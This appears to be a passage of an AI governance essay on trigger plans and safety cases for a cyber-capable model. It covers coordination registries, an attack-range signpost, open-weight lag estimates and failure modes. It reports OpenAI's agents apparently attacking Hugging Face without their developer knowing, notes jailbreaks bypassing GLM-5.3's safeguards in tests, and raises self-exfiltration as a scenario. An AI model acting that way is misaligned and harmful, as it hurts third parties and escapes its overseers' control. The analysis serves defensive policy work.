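Even a binding trigger provides little guidance to other AI developers, hospitals and electricity companies on what to do when it goes off. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that AI companies' policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect how different organisations would respond together if prevention failed. He considers the triggers clear enough inside each company, but says they treat each type of danger separately. For instance, no policy explains who should act if a model copies itself out of a company's control but then fails to improve itself.

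Mengesha describes the policies as containing firm commitments to halt when safeguards are missing, but this has not been true of Anthropic's policy since February. That change makes his main point more important, because other organisations can now assume less about what Anthropic will do.

The Hugging Face attack shows this gap. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Hugging Face was looking for the attacker while OpenAI, which could have stopped the agents, did not know they were responsible. A shared rule for reporting such events might have put the two companies in contact sooner.

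Mengesha proposes a registry run by a public authority. Independent experts would write a set of scenarios, and AI developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would file their plans for each scenario. Each plan would specify what would trigger action, what the organisation would do and what resources it had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans, and the participants would practise them. He cites the 2013 article on policy pathways to support the point that organisations can disclose their responses even when they disagree about probabilities.

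He also cites experiments in which people contribute money to avoid a simulated climate catastrophe. When they don't know where the dangerous threshold lies, cooperation collapses, even though they would all prefer to cooperate. Each person expects the others to give too little and so gives less. Developers who don't know each other's thresholds may reason the same way. A registry would remove the uncertainty about what other developers intend to do, but not the uncertainty about where the danger begins.

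A registry could easily fill up with plans that nobody intends to carry out. Mengesha therefore suggests that organisations put up a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act after their declared trigger was reached. This would make a company's promise close to a binding trigger, and companies would have the same reasons to resist it. It would also reward vagueness, because a company that declares no precise trigger can't lose its bond. To prevent this, the authority would have to reject any plan that didn't name a signpost, a value and a person responsible for acting on it.

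## A trigger plan for one AI safety argument, worked through

The signpost, value and responsible person in a trigger plan each depend on the others. This section works them out for a single argument. The company in the example and its response times are invented, but the other models, their test results and the dates are real.

In April 2026 the company releases a model about as good at cyberattacks as Claude Mythos Preview. Only vetted organisations can use its advanced cyber functions, such as finding unknown software flaws and writing exploits, the programs that use those flaws to break in. Some of the measurements appeared after April, so the company plans with better information than it could have had then.

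Anthropic did something similar with Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic expected other models to gain the same abilities and wanted to give trusted defenders a head start. Those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Because a head start is temporary, a safety argument that relies on one needs an expiry date from the beginning.

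### From a vague premise to a tipping point

The argument has four lines:

1. Claim about the system: only vetted users can reach the model's advanced cyber functions.
2. External premise: attackers cannot pass the vetting or steal the model.
3. External premise: no open-weight model offers the same functions.
4. Conclusion: limiting access keeps these functions from attackers.

The plan monitors line 3. "The same functions" is too vague to test, so the company needs an indicator. AISI built a suitable one called The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it.

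The company sets the tipping point at the first time an open-weight model finishes the range. A single success matters because attackers can try repeatedly. A model that succeeds in a tenth of its attempts has a 1 − 0.9^10 = 65% chance of at least one success in ten. A long run with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 costs an estimated $46, so ten would cost less than $500. The tipping point is cautious because the range has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, whereas failed attempts on a real network might alert the defenders.

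Ten attempts are a weak test. A model with a 10% success rate would fail all ten 35% of the time, and the company would wrongly conclude that its premise still held. Running 30 attempts would reduce the chance of this error to 4% and cost about $1,400.

### Estimating the sell-by date

If open-weight models trail closed ones by four months, the premise should hold for about four months after the company's release. Several groups have measured the gap, including the research institute Epoch AI, which has published two estimates. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) used an index of general capability. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) used an index of cyber tests, on which GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model.

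AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with earlier closed models. On short tasks that test single skills, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it. On simulated networks, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. Help Net Security reports the newest figure, a gap of four to six months, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) attributes to AISI.

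| Estimate | Gap | Sell-by date for an April model |
|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026, general capability | 4 months | August 2026 |
| AISI, July 2026, cyber | 4 to 7 months | August to November 2026 |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026, cyber | 6 to 7 months | October to November 2026 |
| NCSC, December 2026, cyber | 4 to 6 months | August to October 2026 |

The seven-month figure is the most relevant to the chosen indicator, although AISI tested few networks and so considers it weaker evidence. AISI also warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview made. If they don't repeat it, the premise will last longer. But the gap had already narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured through most of 2025, and it could narrow again, so the company plans for August.

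### Where to put the trigger

The signpost is the average number of steps that the best open-weight model completes. The earlier progress of closed models gives a rough idea of how much warning each value would provide. The table's figure for Opus 4.5 is inferred from GLM-5.2, which got as far as Opus 4.5 and averaged 11 steps.

| Closed model | Release | Average steps | Time until a model finished |
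|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 11 | About four and a half months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | About two months |

The company assumes it will test once a month, spend a month on analysis and a decision, and need two months to act. That takes four months, so a trigger at 16 steps would come two months too late. A trigger at 11 steps would leave about two weeks to spare, provided open-weight models advance no faster than the closed ones did.

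That assumption is fragile, and the trigger formulas can't improve on it because the steps are not equally hard. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the cyber skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. A successor that gets past this obstacle might complete many more steps at once.

So the company also shortens its response time. It will test each leading open-weight model within two weeks of release, decide within another week, and prepare its responses before April so that they take only two weeks to carry out. This cuts the total from four months to five weeks. Two weeks for testing is ambitious but possible, since the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) completed its full assessment of GLM-5.2 within 22 days of the model's release, and the company needs only one test.

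### What to do when the trigger goes off

The main response to this trigger is to give more people access, whereas most triggers in AI safety frameworks lead to tighter safeguards. Once attackers have a comparable model, the restriction protects less, but it still keeps the functions from unvetted defenders. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* cites a technology executive who says Hugging Face used open models against OpenAI's agents because it couldn't get access to sufficiently capable frontier models.

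The company therefore vets a second group of defenders in advance, including hospitals, electricity companies and the volunteers who maintain widely used software. It admits them when the signpost reaches 11 steps. OpenAI has already loosened restrictions on such a model, making its GPT-5.5-Cyber more permissive in June, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). The functions stay closed to the general public, because an open-weight model that finishes the range once may still be much weaker than the company's own.

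Wider access doesn't repair the safety case, so the company drafts a replacement for line 3: defenders have already repaired most of the flaws that a model of this kind could exploit in widely used software. This line doesn't depend on open-weight models staying weak, but it requires evidence about repairs. Counting published fixes would be misleading, because a fix can reveal the flaw it repairs. *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the fixes, at about $1,000 per release. The company therefore has to count the machines on which people have installed each fix.

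If the evidence isn't good enough by August, the company can fall back on a narrower claim, that vetting keeps attackers from whatever its model can still do and open-weight models can't. This claim is only a short-term fallback, because the next open-weight release may make it false as well. The company also rules out in advance replacing it with the argument that its model can do no harm because attackers already have something similar. Any developer could use that argument to drop its safeguards as soon as a competitor did.

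| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Premise | No open-weight model offers the same advanced cyber functions |
| Tipping point | An open-weight model finishes The Last Ones at least once in 30 attempts |
| Sell-by date | August to November 2026. The company plans for August |
| Signpost | Average steps completed by the best open-weight model |
| Testing | An outside tester runs the range within two weeks of each leading release, and monthly on older models |
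| Trigger at 11 steps | The head of security admits the second group of defenders, and the safety officer completes the replacement argument |
| Trigger at 16 steps, or the tipping point | The safety officer reopens the safety case within a week. The company stops relying on line 3 and publishes the argument it now relies on |
| Lost measurement | Six weeks without a valid test count as reaching 11 steps |
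| Fixed review | 1 July 2026, then every two months |
| Authority | The outside tester declares that a trigger has been reached. The chief executive can overrule a response only by publishing the reasons |

The head of security can act without further approval, because a board meeting could use up most of the two weeks. The safety officer should not be responsible for sales, because sales might suffer when the company admits that its argument has failed.

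### The plan in the summer of 2026

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. Under the plan, the tester would have reported 11 steps by 30 June, the head of security would have acted by 7 July, and the second group of defenders would have had access by 21 July.

On 16 July another Chinese developer, Moonshot, launched Kimi K3 and promised its weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI tested it jointly, and CAISI (2026) published the results on 23 July. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and finished the range in one attempt out of ten. The first open-weight model known to have passed 16 steps was therefore also the first to finish, so a trigger at 16 steps would have given no warning, instead of the two months that the history of closed models suggested.

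With that trigger and its original response times, the company would have needed another three months from 23 July, so its response would not have been working until late October. With the trigger at 11 steps but the same slow response, it could have finished as late as mid-October. Under the full plan, the defenders get access six days before the promised date for the weights. That margin is thin, because if the tester had taken 22 days, as CAISI did for GLM-5.2, the defenders would have got access two days after the promised date.

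It is debatable whether Kimi K3 offered the same functions. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. In a separate set of 41 tasks on the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, they wrote exploits that could run any code in 20 tasks on average, and Kimi K3 wrote none. The company could fairly say that its own model was still much better, but after the tipping point it has to make that case in a reassessment and can't keep relying on line 3 without one.

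A stronger candidate appeared a month later. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), delayed the weights by two weeks to strengthen its safety and security controls. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete exploits without human help. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. Lee and Barry's index gives a less alarming result, because counting back its six to seven months from GLM-5.3 leads to January or February, before Mythos Preview. A company with no agreed tipping point could therefore have chosen whichever measurement suited it in the autumn.

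### Four ways the plan could fail

The jump to Kimi K3 was fairly mild because GLM-5.2 had reached the 11-step trigger a month earlier. If one open-weight model had stopped at step 8 and the next had finished the range, every trigger would have gone off at once, and the company would have been up to five weeks late. No trigger value can remove this delay, but preparing the responses in advance limits it.

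A jump can happen without a new release. In May AISI reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, and warned that such updates can change its estimates of what the best models can do. Anyone can train an open-weight model further or connect it to better tools, so the plan repeats the test on older models every month. The tester should also use the best public tools. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly.

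A second danger is that the test stops measuring what the argument depends on. The Last Ones works well for the April model because its upper limit is also the tipping point. If the company then released a much better model under the same restrictions, the monthly tests would still produce valid results, so the rule about lost measurements would not apply. But those results would no longer show whether open-weight models had caught up.

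The obvious replacement is AISI's Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that, unlike The Last Ones, it contains no planted route for the attacker. But success rates on it went from zero to 100% between one model and the next, so an early trigger would have to be based on partial progress. AISI also plans to strengthen the network's isolation and add a second starting position, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, so a plan that uses Zero Energy should specify the version.

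The plan works less well when a developer releases a model without notice. Moonshot gave 11 days' notice of Kimi K3's weights and Z.ai gave two weeks' notice of GLM-5.3's, but the next developer may give none. The company would then learn the test result up to two weeks after the release. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models' cyber risk does not so far cover open models. The plan also misses any model that criminals improve and keep to themselves, because the tester never sees it.

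Evidence from real attacks might reveal such a model. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October that people called "Black October". More disclosures could mean that attackers have better tools or that defenders are using theirs well, so a rise is a good reason to investigate but wouldn't be a reliable trigger.

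Finally, a premise that nobody listed could fail, and events in the summer of 2026 revealed at least two such premises. The first was that other companies would guard their closed models. For the 11 days before its weights were due, Kimi K3 was available only through a service, so line 3 was still true. But its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the tests, and an attacker who signed up might have had the same help. The second was that the company could decide who used its own models. In June the American government blocked foreign access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended the model worldwide, as South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* reports. A similar order would prevent the company from admitting the second group of defenders.

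### What a fixed review date adds

A review on a set date doesn't depend on a signal, so it can catch problems that the signpost wasn't designed to detect. The company holds its first review on 1 July, about five weeks before the earliest sell-by date, which leaves time for the whole response. Reviewers check whether the test still fits the model on sale, and whether anything has happened since the last review that the argument doesn't account for. The suspension of Fable 5 was only days or weeks old at that point, and a reviewer who checked the plan against a similar order would have found that the plan didn't cover one.

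Reviews alone would have been too slow. The next review after 1 July is on 1 September, five weeks after the promised date for Kimi K3's weights. To catch every release within two weeks, the company would have to hold a review every fortnight, and its staff would soon treat the reviews as a formality.

| Failure | Triggers | Fixed review |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump | Late, but with a response ready | Only if the date happens to fall in time |
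| Test no longer fits the model | Missed | Caught at the next review |
| Unannounced public release | Caught within about two weeks | Usually later |
| Attackers' private model | Missed | Caught only if attacks leave evidence |
| Unlisted premise | Missed | Caught if a reviewer thinks to ask |

Triggers and a fixed review date work best together. The company reopens the argument when a trigger goes off or the date arrives, whichever comes first. Missing the date should also have a consequence, because otherwise a busy company could postpone the review. Under this plan, the argument lapses unless the safety officer renews it in writing, and the company can't release a new version of the model until the officer does so.

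The NCSC has given organisations a much looser rule of this kind. In December 2026 it advised them to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. An analysis written in December 2025 would have been a year old by then, at least twice the gap the NCSC cites between open and closed models.

The same calculation is now urgent for models at the level of GPT-6 Astra, whose most advanced cyber functions OpenAI has restricted since September. If open-weight models lag by four to six months, they would reach comparable abilities between January and March 2027. The NCSC expects them to do so at some point in 2027. A company with a similar model that began its response in early December and needed four months would finish in April, after the January to March period had ended. A company that had prepared and needed only five weeks would finish in early January.
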